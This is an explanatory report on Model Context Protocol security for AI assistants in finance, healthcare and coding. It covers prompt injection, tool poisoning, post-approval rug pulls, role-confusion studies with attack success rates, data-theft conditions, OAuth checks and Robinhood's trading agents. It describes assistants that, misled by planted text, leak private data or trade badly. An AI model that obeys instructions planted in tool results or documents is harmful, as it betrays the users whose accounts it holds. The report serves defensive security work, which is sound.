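# Model Context Protocol security for AI assistants in finance, healthcare and software development

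## How AI assistants use tools and how outsiders can steer them

An AI assistant is a large language model, a program that generates text, connected to other software so that it can act on a user's behalf. Vendors often call it an agent. The model uses the other software through tools, which can search a mailbox, place an order for shares or run a command on a developer's computer. Granados (2026) notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out. With tools, the model takes the steps itself, so anyone who can influence the text it reads may also be able to influence what happens in the user's accounts.

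The common way to connect a model to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, engineers at the AI company Anthropic, which released it in November 2024. Developers previously had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source, and MCP gave them a single format for every connection. OpenAI and Google adopted it in the spring of 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP's maintainers publish a new version of the specification every six months. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027. Retired features keep working for at least a year, so old and new behaviour will coexist.

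Use of MCP has grown fast. In April 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, Soria Parra put downloads of the protocol's software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build on MCP, at more than 110 million a month. By late July the maintainers counted close to half a billion a month, according to their release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but figures closer to actual use also suggest growth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the directory for its assistant Claude at over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. Tool calls by ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The Foundation gave no absolute number,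 so the base may have been small.

### One request, step by step

MCP divides the work among a host, servers and clients. The host is the application in which the user works, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers across the internet. A client is a component inside the host that communicates over MCP with exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Because the model never contacts a server directly, *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), treats the host as the security boundary.

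Suppose a user asks an assistant to help prepare for tomorrow's meeting. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation sets out the exchange of messages, which here would run roughly as follows:

1. Before the user types anything, each client asks its server for a list of tools. The calendar server returns a name for each tool, a description in ordinary prose of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. The people who run the servers wrote this text.
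2. The user types the request. Nothing else in the conversation need come from the user.
3. The model picks a tool on the strength of the descriptions and produces a tool call, consisting of the tool's name and its inputs (tomorrow's date, for instance). The host intercepts the call. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification a person should always be able to refuse it, but this is a recommendation, and each host decides how to ask or whether to ask at all.
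4. The client passes the call to the calendar server, which looks up the meeting and returns a result: the title, the attendees, and a notes field that the meeting's organiser filled in.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it together with everything before it and either answers or calls another tool. Here it would probably search for related emails and chat messages, then open a shared document, and each result would bring in more text by other people.

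By the time the model writes its briefing, the user may have contributed a dozen words to a conversation of several thousand.

Servers receive much less of the conversation than the model does. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specification, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. This protects each server's data from other servers, but it doesn't stop one server's output from influencing how the model uses another. A sentence in a calendar result can still affect the next request the model sends to the email server, because both servers' text ends up in the same conversation.

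### Why the model cannot reliably tell orders from information

All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database can never treat the form's contents as part of it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never get such a solution, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate channel for commands.

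The host's software labels each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool, and developers train the model to give the user's words priority over a tool's. Special markers, which an outsider cannot type into a document, separate the messages. A model could in principle tell who said what by looking back to the last genuine marker, and *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fairly easy task. According to the paper, models don't do this because style and label nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so a model that goes by style does just as well in training as one that goes by the label.

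Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model relies on role labels or writing style when the two conflict. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. Then they took a conversation about gardening, removed its labels and marked all of it as the user's words. The probes still scored passages in the style of the model's private reasoning at 85% as the model's own reasoning and only 2% as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

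Hidden commands do not always work. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues planted a plain command in a web page and counted an attack as successful if the assistant uploaded a secret file. Most of the models did so in 0–2% of attempts, and one small model in 26%. When the planted text also imitated the model's reasoning, the range was 56–70%. Edelman and colleagues got several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, to carry out a planted task more than 95% of the time. However, those were ordinary office tasks that the models would have done for the user anyway, and the researchers could put any text into a tool result, which some real tools would filter. The figure is therefore better evidence of how badly models confuse who wrote a piece of text than of how often a real attack would succeed.

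### The attacks and their names

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct the model. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to break its rules. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document or a tool result, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. David C describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV for interview.

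In information injection, an attacker plants false content that contains no instructions but leads the assistant to the wrong conclusion. For example, a fabricated report that a company has lost its main customer can lead a trading assistant to sell the shares. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of such attacks on trading agents, distinguishes the control plane (the assistant's instructions, role and choice of tools) from the data plane (the information the assistant is meant to act on). Almost all earlier security research concerned the control plane. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop prompt injection but not information injection. A trading assistant could avoid false news by ignoring all news, but it would then be of little use.

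Tool poisoning puts a hostile instruction in a tool's description. In an example from AI Central's *The Model Context Problem*, the user sees a simple calculator, but its description tells the model to read a private key file and pass the contents along with the sum. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that such instructions are hard to spot because the description is free text that the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems never show. If a host loads every description at the start, the poisoned one reaches the model even if nobody uses the calculator.

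A post-approval change, which the literature calls a rug pull, alters a tool after the user has approved it. For example, a weather tool that was harmless in March might carry a hostile description in April. MCP allows tool lists to change by design. A server can notify clients that its tools have changed, and the host then typically fetches the new list and updates what the model sees. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can switch descriptions at will. A server on the user's own machine changes only when the user installs an update, so the user can inspect the update first, though few do.

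"Confused deputy" is an older computer security term for a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for them. An email assistant becomes one when a stranger's message gets it to forward the user's password reset emails. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. Server software can have the same problem even when no model is involved. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a tool server often uses its own credentials to act for many callers, so it has to check on every call whether the caller may access the requested item. Otherwise, one customer can open another's shopping cart. Model Context Protocol security guidance covers a related case, in which a server relays requests to an outside service and a malicious client obtains access without the user's proper consent. Conventional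 authorization rules and careful programming can address these server flaws.

### Stealing data and doing damage

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the assistant's capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, the model follows them and fetches private data, and a tool sends the data out. Even a tool that only loads an image from a web address, or shows the user a link to click, can pass information to whoever runs that address.

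The meeting request meets two of the three conditions. Calendar entries and emails contain private data, and they are untrusted because almost anyone can send an invitation or a message. If the user has also connected a tool that sends email or fetches web pages, all three conditions are met, even if no server is defective. The protocol's maintainers drew the same conclusion in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, the labels a server uses to mark its tools as, for example, read-only or destructive. They wrote that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk belongs to the session as a whole. They cited a demonstration that needed only a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A single server can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the official server of the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public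 issues that anyone may file, read private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

Removing any one of the capabilities blocks this kind of theft, and Willison sees no other safe option for people who combine tools themselves. However, an assistant that can read everything but cannot contact anyone is much less useful.

It is also incomplete, since an assistant can do serious damage without leaking any data. Gaire and colleagues describe a hostile document in a company's knowledge base that causes the model to wrongly treat deleting a database as permitted. Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025) covers such cases. Under this rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change state or communicate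 externally. Changing state here means altering anything outside the conversation, such as by making a payment or editing a file.

Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), objected that the rule still treats one dangerous pair of properties as safe. An assistant that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta could reply that anything worth protecting from change counts as a sensitive system, so such an assistant would have all three properties. But then the properties are no longer separate, and the rule amounts to barring an assistant from consequential actions in any session that contains untrusted text. That rule is hard to follow for a deployer, the organisation or person who connects the assistant to its tools. A deployer can block unknown web addresses to prevent a leak, but it cannot reasonably block the trade, prescription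 or code change for which it installed the assistant.

Finance, healthcare and software development differ in what the assistant reads, what it may do, and how easily people can undo the result. A trading assistant reads news, prices and strangers' social media posts, and it may place orders or move money. The owner can sell what it wrongly bought, but only at the new price. A clinical assistant reads records with entries from hospital staff, outside clinics and patients, and it may draft or place orders for treatment. Staff can correct a false entry more easily than its effect on a patient. A coding assistant reads repositories, bug reports and packages from the public internet, often while holding the developer's own credentials and permission to run commands. Developers can restore the old code in seconds with version control, but that doesn't undo the harm if the new code has already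 reached customers or someone has copied the credentials.

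## What the Model Context Protocol secures and what it leaves to the deployer

The protocol's security rules mostly cover which program is calling a server, on whose behalf, and with what permissions. At launch it had no such rules. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces how later versions added them, from a first framework in March 2025 to the version of 28 July 2026. Authorization is still optional, and it covers only servers that a client reaches over HTTP. A server on the user's own machine usually communicates with the client through a direct channel called stdio and takes any credentials it needs from the machine's settings.

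### How a client gets a token

MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. An authorization server handles the login and issues the token. The MCP server, which holds the data or tools, checks the token. One company may run both servers, or the MCP server may rely on someone else's login service.

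Suppose a user connects an assistant to a remote calendar server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it and points to a metadata document, a machine-readable description of how to log in. It should also name the scopes the request needs, meaning the data and actions that the token must permit.
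2. The document lists one or more authorization servers. The client picks one and fetches that server's own metadata, which includes its issuer identifier, a web address that serves as its name.
3. The client identifies itself with a client ID, which tells the authorization server which application is asking.
4. The client creates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server's login page. The request includes a scrambled version of the secret and the address of the calendar server, where the client intends to use the token. The client also records the issuer identifier.
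5. The user logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, and should add its issuer identifier.
6. The client compares that identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server checks it every time.

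The secret in steps 4 and 6 is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the secret. A client must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for PKCE.

The first two steps carry a risk because the client follows addresses from a server that may be hostile. Model Context Protocol security guidance describes a server that sends a client to an address inside the client's network, where a cloud provider's service may return credentials. Clients running in a data centre therefore need to block private addresses or send these requests through a filter.

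### What the token checks prevent

A token should work at only one server. Suppose the user has also connected a weather server, and both it and the calendar server trust the same authorization server. If the calendar server accepted any token from that authorization server, the weather server's operator could use the token it receives to read the user's calendar. To prevent this, the client names the intended server when it requests a token. The authorization server records that server as the token's audience, and any other server must reject the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this restriction depends on the authorization server supporting it, which not all do.

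For the same reason, an MCP server must not forward the user's token to another service. If the calendar server uses an outside storage provider, it needs a separate token for that provider. Otherwise the provider's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, and someone who steals a token could use the MCP server as a relay.

Issuer validation, the comparison in step 6, prevents a mix-up attack. An assistant with many servers deals with many authorization servers, one of which may be hostile. The client begins a login with the hostile one, which redirects the user's browser to an honest one. The user sees a genuine login page and approves, and the honest server returns a code. Without the check, the client would send that code to the hostile server, because it began the login there. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the secret along with the code. The issuer check stops the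 attack because the honest server's identifier in the response doesn't match the hostile server's identifier in the client's record. However, the July version only recommends that authorization servers include their identifier. If a server neither advertises nor sends one, the client goes ahead without the check. The maintainers expect to make the identifier mandatory in a later version.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) also requires an earlier check, on the metadata itself. A client must discard a metadata document if its issuer identifier differs from the one the client used to look it up. A hostile server therefore cannot impersonate an honest one just by putting the honest server's identifier in its own metadata.

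Client credentials, which are the client ID and any secret that proves the client's identity, need similar care. A developer can register a client with an authorization server in advance, or the client can register itself automatically, a method that the July version deprecates. Either way, the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the client to store the credentials under the issuer identifier of the authorization server that issued them and to use them only with that server. Without this rule, an attacker who took over an MCP server could name a new authorization server and collect the credentials that the client uses at the real one.

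The recommended method for a client and server with no previous relationship avoids the problem by using the web address of a public document describing the client as the client ID. Any authorization server can fetch the document, so the client has nothing to re-register. However, a malicious program on the user's computer can still impersonate a well-known client by giving that client's address, and the user then sees the well-known client's name on the approval page. This is possible because the document proves who controls a web domain, but not which local program will receive the authorization code.

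Scopes limit what a valid token permits. A client should request only the scopes that the server specifies in its first refusal. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose assistant has no good way to choose among them. Servers that publish all their scopes will therefore tend to receive tokens with full access. The security guidance recommends starting with scopes for low-risk reading. If the client later attempts an operation that needs another scope, the server refuses and specifies the missing scope, and the client asks the user to approve it.

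All of these protections can work correctly while an attacker manipulates the assistant. If hidden text in a calendar invitation makes the assistant forward the user's email, the email server receives a token from the right issuer, for the right audience, with permission to send, so the request passes the server's authorization checks.

### What the removal of sessions changes

Until July, a client began with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to send with every later request. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, points out that session IDs were worth stealing because anyone who held one could impersonate the user. All three work at Akamai, which sells protection for such traffic.

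The new version removes the handshake and the session, mainly to make servers easier to scale. According to the maintainers' announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol (2026)), any copy of a server can now answer any request, because each request contains everything needed to process it. A server therefore has to check the token, its audience and its scope on every call, instead of checking the user once and trusting later requests. It also has to distrust the descriptive fields that now travel with each request. These fields are unsigned, so a server that relied on them would let anyone in. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that labels itself an authenticated administrator.

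Many servers still need to remember things between calls. In the maintainers' example, a shopping server creates a basket and returns a basket ID, known as a state handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary input when it adds an item. Session IDs travelled in the technical part of the message, where the model never saw them, but a handle is part of the conversation. Injected text may cause the model to reveal the handle, and another connected tool may receive it by mistake.

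Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, concludes that anyone who can read or insert a handle holds a valid credential. That is true only if the server checks nothing but the handle. Under the security guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token and reject it when anyone else presents it. They should also make handles random, so nobody can guess them, and let them expire.

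With those precautions, a stranger can't use a stolen handle. The handle still works for the user's own assistant, which is the harder case. If injected text tells the assistant to change the delivery address on the basket, the precautions don't block the request, because it comes from the right user with the right handle.

### How a deployer can block a call, and how a server can ask first

The July version makes it easier for a deployer to stop particular calls. Companies often route traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between their assistants and the servers and can refuse requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specification now requires every request to include its type in a header called `Mcp-Method`, and every tool call to also include the tool's name in `Mcp-Name`. Headers are separate from the body of a web request, so the gateway can read them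 without opening the body.

For example, a company might want its assistant to read account balances but never trade. Its gateway could refuse every `tools/call` request for the `place_order` tool. A list of approved tools would be safer than a list of banned ones, because a server's operator chooses the tool names and can offer the same function under a new name.

An attacker might put a harmless name in the header and the real one in the message, so servers must compare the two and reject a mismatch. Servers on older versions don't make this comparison, so the specification advises gateways that enforce rules based on the headers to refuse older requests. *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), a scan by Censys, a company that maps the public internet, found that 89.4% of reachable MCP services used the March 2025 version, although two newer versions existed at the time of the scan. A gateway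 that followed the specification's advice would cut off servers like these until someone updated them.

A server can also have selected inputs copied into headers. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests gateways could use these headers to set limits by region or customer. Developers have to choose the inputs carefully, since a password or patient's name in a header may end up in the logs of every machine the request passes through.

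A gateway that filters calls by tool name cannot distinguish an email the user wanted to send from one an attacker wanted sent. Calls to a stdio server on the user's own machine also don't pass through the gateway.

For some actions, the server can ask the user for confirmation before it finishes. Earlier versions of the protocol let a server contact the client without first receiving a request, so a user could get an unexpected prompt. Under *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a server can only ask in reply to a request. In the maintainers' example, the assistant calls a tool that deletes files. Before deleting anything, the server returns the question "Delete 3 files?" with a block of data recording where it stopped. The host shows the user the question. The client then repeats the original call with the answer and the same block of data, and the server deletes the files.

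The server has to check that nobody has altered the block in the meantime. In the example, the block is only a lightly encoded list of the three files, so someone who controlled the client could get approval for those files and then substitute others. Zavodchik and colleagues note that the specification warns developers to verify this data but prescribes no method. A cryptographic signature would let the server detect any change.

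Confirmation also depends on the host and server being trustworthy. The server cannot verify whether a person or software answered, and the operator of a malicious server has no reason to request confirmation. Confirmation is most useful when a trustworthy server holds something valuable and an attacker has misled the assistant calling it.

### The NSA's concerns, before and after July

The US National Security Agency published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026, when the November 2025 version of the protocol was current. It raises eight concerns: access control, serialization, approval, tokens, misconfiguration, inconsistent behaviour, logs, and denial of service. Its general criticism is that the protocol guarantees so little that security depends on the discipline of whoever builds and runs a system.

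The July version makes the most progress on tokens. The NSA had warned that someone who hijacked a session could impersonate a client, and that MCP left the expiry and renewal of tokens to developers. The July version removes protocol sessions, and its issuer check blocks one way of stealing authorization codes, but it still only recommends short lifetimes for access tokens. It also doesn't resolve the NSA's concern about repeated requests, since MCP doesn't ensure that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. A payment server has to recognise duplicates itself, or it may pay twice.

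The NSA worried that servers loosely check serialized data, which is structured data converted to text for transmission, and that someone could hide code or prompts in it. Developers can now describe a tool's inputs more exactly, and software must not automatically fetch parts of such a description from outside addresses. These changes help against malformed data, but a rule that requires a notes field to contain text of a certain length cannot establish whether the text is an instruction.

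The new version standardises the names of the log fields that let an organisation follow one request from the host through every service it reaches, but the organisation still decides what to record. The maintainers also now require a matching test before a change to the standard becomes final, which should reduce differences between implementations. These tests won't remove the inconsistency in the NSA's example of a travel assistant, which may or may not connect a request to an earlier email about holiday plans. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency by placing suitable material in the conversation beforehand.

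The protocol leaves access control largely to the deployer. The NSA found that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with authentication often fail to separate permission to read from permission to delete. Scopes can separate the two, but only if the server's operators define them. The NSA, like Willison, cites the GitHub server, whose users gave its tools blanket access instead of permission for particular repositories or operations.

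Approval has improved least. In one demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description caused the client to expose the user's messages without the user noticing or approving it. The July rules on authorization would not have prevented this, because the client was entitled to read the messages. They also do not require a host to ask the user again when an approved tool changes.

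The new version does not address misconfiguration either. The NSA's example is a simple weather server that someone sets up without restrictions and later adapts to handle sensitive data. Denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a server, may even have become easier. An optional extension supports long-running tasks, and Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker can start a resource-intensive one with a single request and then disconnect. Operators need limits on how much work each user can start.

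Most of the NSA's recommendations are ordinary security practice, and an organisation can apply them whatever version its servers use:

- Choose maintained server software, review its code, and keep an inventory so that known flaws get patched.
- Separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, and prefer a local server for private information.
- Run each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach.
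- Filter outgoing connections, so that a misled assistant cannot send data just anywhere.
- Check the inputs of every call, and treat every tool's output as untrusted when it passes to the next step.
- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, to prevent tampering and replay.
- Log every call and search the organisation's own network for servers that nobody authorised.

These measures address different attackers. In the WhatsApp case, keeping the unvetted server away from an assistant with access to private messages would have helped, but signing would not have, because the hostile description came from the server the user had connected.

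Local servers need particular caution because installing one means running a program with the client's privileges. The security guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the exact start-up command and get the user's approval. However, OX Security, whose report Kale cites, considers the start-up mechanism itself a design flaw.

### How many servers are open to anyone

If a server accepts calls from anyone, an attacker can use it without misleading a model. Several groups have searched the internet for such servers, but their figures do not show a trend because they counted different things. In December 2025, the security company Bitsight reported roughly 1,000 servers without authorization controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Another scan, reported in Techzine's *Rapid adoption of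 AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP*, found 1,862 servers without authentication, and every server in a random sample of them responded without a login.

The Censys scan of 28 April 2026 found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses. The count includes every service Censys could reach, even those that may require a login before doing anything useful. The 687 services that advertised control over a system, such as running commands, are more worrying.

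*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers by sending MCP requests to candidates. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Servers without authentication aren't necessarily dangerous, since some may offer only public information. However, the study examined a random selection of them and reported one that exposed real sensitive data.

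*Exposed by Design* (2026) went further and tested how servers behaved. In four rounds during July 2026, its researchers gathered addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, finding 68 vulnerabilities. They reported that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, compared with the roughly 70% implied by the other study, perhaps because open servers are easier to test. Both figures include servers protected by a fixed key, so a server without OAuth was not necessarily open to anyone. Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared. A company that scans its network once a quarter would miss many such servers.

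*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports the lowest estimate, from a September census of 14,353 servers that included some with no remote address. Its automated scan flagged unauthenticated network exposure in nearly one server in ten, and correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 6.83%. Of the servers using a connection method MCP has since retired, 44.2% had at least one serious finding, compared with 12.3% of those using the current method.

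The same census detected no tool poisoning. If the scan can recognise a poisoned description, this gives a statistical upper limit of 0.027% of servers, or about four in the whole population. Missing logins appear to be far more common than hostile descriptions. But this offers a deployer little reassurance, because one poisoned server is enough to cause harm if the deployer's users install it, and a scan cannot detect later changes to a server that has already been approved.

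### Who has to do what

The table shows who must provide each control. The last column applies when every login was correct but hostile text has still misled the assistant.

| Control | Who provides it | Effect on a misled assistant with valid access |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for issuing and checking tokens | Protocol, where the deployer uses authorization | None: the token is genuine |
| Requiring a login at all | Deployer | None: the assistant has logged in |
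| Checking the issuer and keeping client credentials separate | Host, through its client | None: the login was honest |
| Checking each token's audience and scope | Server | Blocks only actions outside the scope |
| Tying state handles to a user | Server | None: the request comes from the right user |
| Granting narrow permissions | Deployer, using the scopes a server offers | Reduces the possible damage |
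| Matching headers to the message | Server, as the protocol requires | None directly, but makes blocking at a gateway reliable |
| Blocking tools at a gateway | Deployer | Stops banned tools, but not misuse of permitted ones |
| Asking the user before a tool call | Host | Stops the call if the user notices the problem |
| Requesting confirmation during a call | Server asks, host shows the question | Stops the action if the user notices the problem |
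| Asking again when a tool changes | Host | Can expose a changed description, but not a hostile document |
| Sandboxing tools and filtering outgoing traffic | Deployer | Limits what the assistant can damage or leak |
| Keeping untrusted content away from sensitive tools | Deployer | Can prevent the attack, at the cost of usefulness |

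## Assistants that can trade and pay

Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million customers, opened its systems to AI agents on 27 May 2026 through two products, each with its own MCP server (Robinhood, 2026). With Agentic Trading, customers connect an assistant they already use, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and let it buy and sell shares. The Agentic Credit Card gives the assistant a card number so that it can pay for things.

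By late September, customers had opened over 150,000 agentic trading accounts, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to a second announcement by Robinhood (2026). Looking up a share price counts as a use, so the number of trades is probably far lower, though Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, treats these uses as transactions. Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it lists, gives more informative figures from the company, about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trading. That averages around $8,000 per account, counting the same money again each time an agent reinvests it.

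### What the agent can reach

A Robinhood customer opens a separate account for the agent and deposits money in it, and the agent can place trades only there. An early list of the agent's tools, in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, includes looking up accounts and prices and simulating, placing or cancelling an order. The list has no tool for withdrawing money, and Finder reports that agents still cannot transfer cryptocurrency. An attacker who misleads a trading agent therefore can't just tell it to pay them, and would have to profit indirectly, for instance by getting it to buy a thinly traded share that they own and want to sell.

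The agent can read much more than it can trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances, order history and watchlists. Someone who gives an agent $200 to experiment with may also be letting it see the accounts that hold their life savings. Once the data reaches an outside AI provider, that provider's terms govern it and Robinhood's security no longer covers it.

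The credit card server gives the agent narrower access. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent sees only the number, settings and purchase history of a virtual card made for it. Robinhood could presumably have restricted the trading server in the same way, but an agent that saw only its own account couldn't check the customer's whole portfolio for concentrated risks, which is one of the uses Robinhood advertises. A customer can connect both servers to one assistant, which then has both sets of permissions.

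The agent has to find the product and reach the checkout without the card server's help, then fetch the card number. By the time it pays, it has usually read web pages written by strangers. A hostile page could include instructions to buy the wrong thing or reveal the number. If the number leaks, the customer can delete the virtual card without replacing the main one.

### Approvals, and how they have changed

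At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", but customers could tell an agent to trade without asking them first. Agents used separate tools to simulate and place orders. Unless Robinhood's server required a simulation before accepting an order, a misled assistant could skip the preview.

In September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app on a model the customer chooses. Trade approvals are on by default, but the customer can switch them off at any time. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers who use them don't yet have the setting. The terms for Cortex, another Robinhood assistant, require the customer to tap a final confirmation button before any transaction.

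Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. Customers who want it to trade while they sleep will presumably turn approvals off. A later section covers whether people read approval requests carefully.

Customers receive a notification after each trade, can follow a live feed, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. These controls help customers prevent further trades, but not reverse those already made. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of pre-release terms for employees testing the in-app agent, switching the agent off did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. The same terms allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. The public terms may differ, but at that rate an agent could make many trades while a customer slept for eight hours.

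For the credit card, the customer must either approve each purchase or set a monthly limit. Fortune (2026) also describes optional alerts for purchases above a chosen amount.

Agentic Trading began with shares only, but Finder reports that it now includes options and cryptocurrency. Futures and event contracts are still to come. Risk assessments made in May were based on a narrower range of investments.

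Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade, including those the agent places without asking. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Yet in its launch announcement, it promised that support staff could compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. That comparison may be difficult with an outside agent, because Robinhood's server receives the agent's calls but not the conversation. The employee terms for the in-app agent provided for logging prompts, replies and actions, which would make a dispute much easier to investigate.

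Other firms set different limits. Webull, another US broker, also accepts outside agents and lets them trade futures and event contracts, according to Finder. SoFi offers Composer, which carries out fixed strategies that the customer has reviewed. This gives hostile text less opportunity to influence trades, since a news story can't change a fixed rule. Agent OS, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched in August 2026, has no built-in loss limits and leaves customers to set limits on subaccounts, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

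### A $2,000 account with a $500 order cap

Roberts reports that customers can limit how much Robinhood's in-app agents trade at a time. Suppose a customer puts $2,000 into an agentic account and caps each order at $500. The account cannot borrow, and the agent can only buy shares and sell the ones it has bought. Suppose the agent then reads hostile text and starts buying worthless stock.

A share price can't fall below zero, and the agent can't spend cash that isn't there. So the account can't fall below zero either:

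maximum loss = balance when the attack begins = $2,000

However many trades the agent makes, the amount at risk is the account's current balance, not the original deposit. If the account has grown to $2,600, then $2,600 is at risk, along with any money the customer adds during the attack.

The order cap doesn't lower this total. It limits the first bad purchase to $500, but the agent can make four purchases in a few seconds and spend everything. The cap becomes much more useful alongside a rate limit. Say the agent may place one order an hour, beginning immediately, and the customer disconnects it after two and a half hours. It has then made three purchases and lost at most $1,500. If the account starts in cash and the agent makes *n* purchases before the customer steps in:

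maximum loss = the smaller of $2,000 and $500 × *n*

Robinhood's announcements mention no rate limit, so in practice *n* depends on how fast the customer reacts to notifications.

These are worst cases. If the agent buys $500 of Ford shares at the market price, the shares are still worth about $500 a moment later, and an attacker gains nothing. To profit, the attacker needs the agent to trade at a bad price. The attacker might sell the agent $500 of thinly traded shares at an inflated price, then buy them back for 20% less. Each round trip would lose the customer $100. Fifteen would take the account from $2,000 to $500 without any order exceeding the cap, so a limit on order size alone is weak protection.

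These limits on losses don't protect information. Say the same customer has $80,000 in another Robinhood account. The agent can read that account's number, holdings and history without placing an order, so the cap, rate limit and trade approval don't apply. If the customer has also connected a tool that sends email or opens web pages, all three of Willison's conditions for data theft are met. The same information would be exposed if the agentic account held only $20. Disconnecting the agent prevents further reading but can't recover data that has already been sent elsewhere.

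A fraudster who knows someone's exact holdings can pose convincingly as their broker, so the loss could be far more than $2,000. The customer can reduce this risk by not giving the trading assistant any tools that can send data elsewhere. Robinhood could reduce it further by offering a permission that lets the assistant read only the agentic account.

### How borrowing breaks the limit

The $2,000 limit on losses holds only if the agent trades with the customer's own money. With margin, the broker lends the customer money to invest. If the agent borrows another $2,000 and buys $4,000 of shares, a 60% fall leaves the shares worth $1,600 while the customer owes the broker $2,000. After the shares are sold, the customer has lost the whole deposit and still owes $400 plus interest. Brokers usually sell the shares before losses get that large, but they can't always do so when a price collapses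 overnight.

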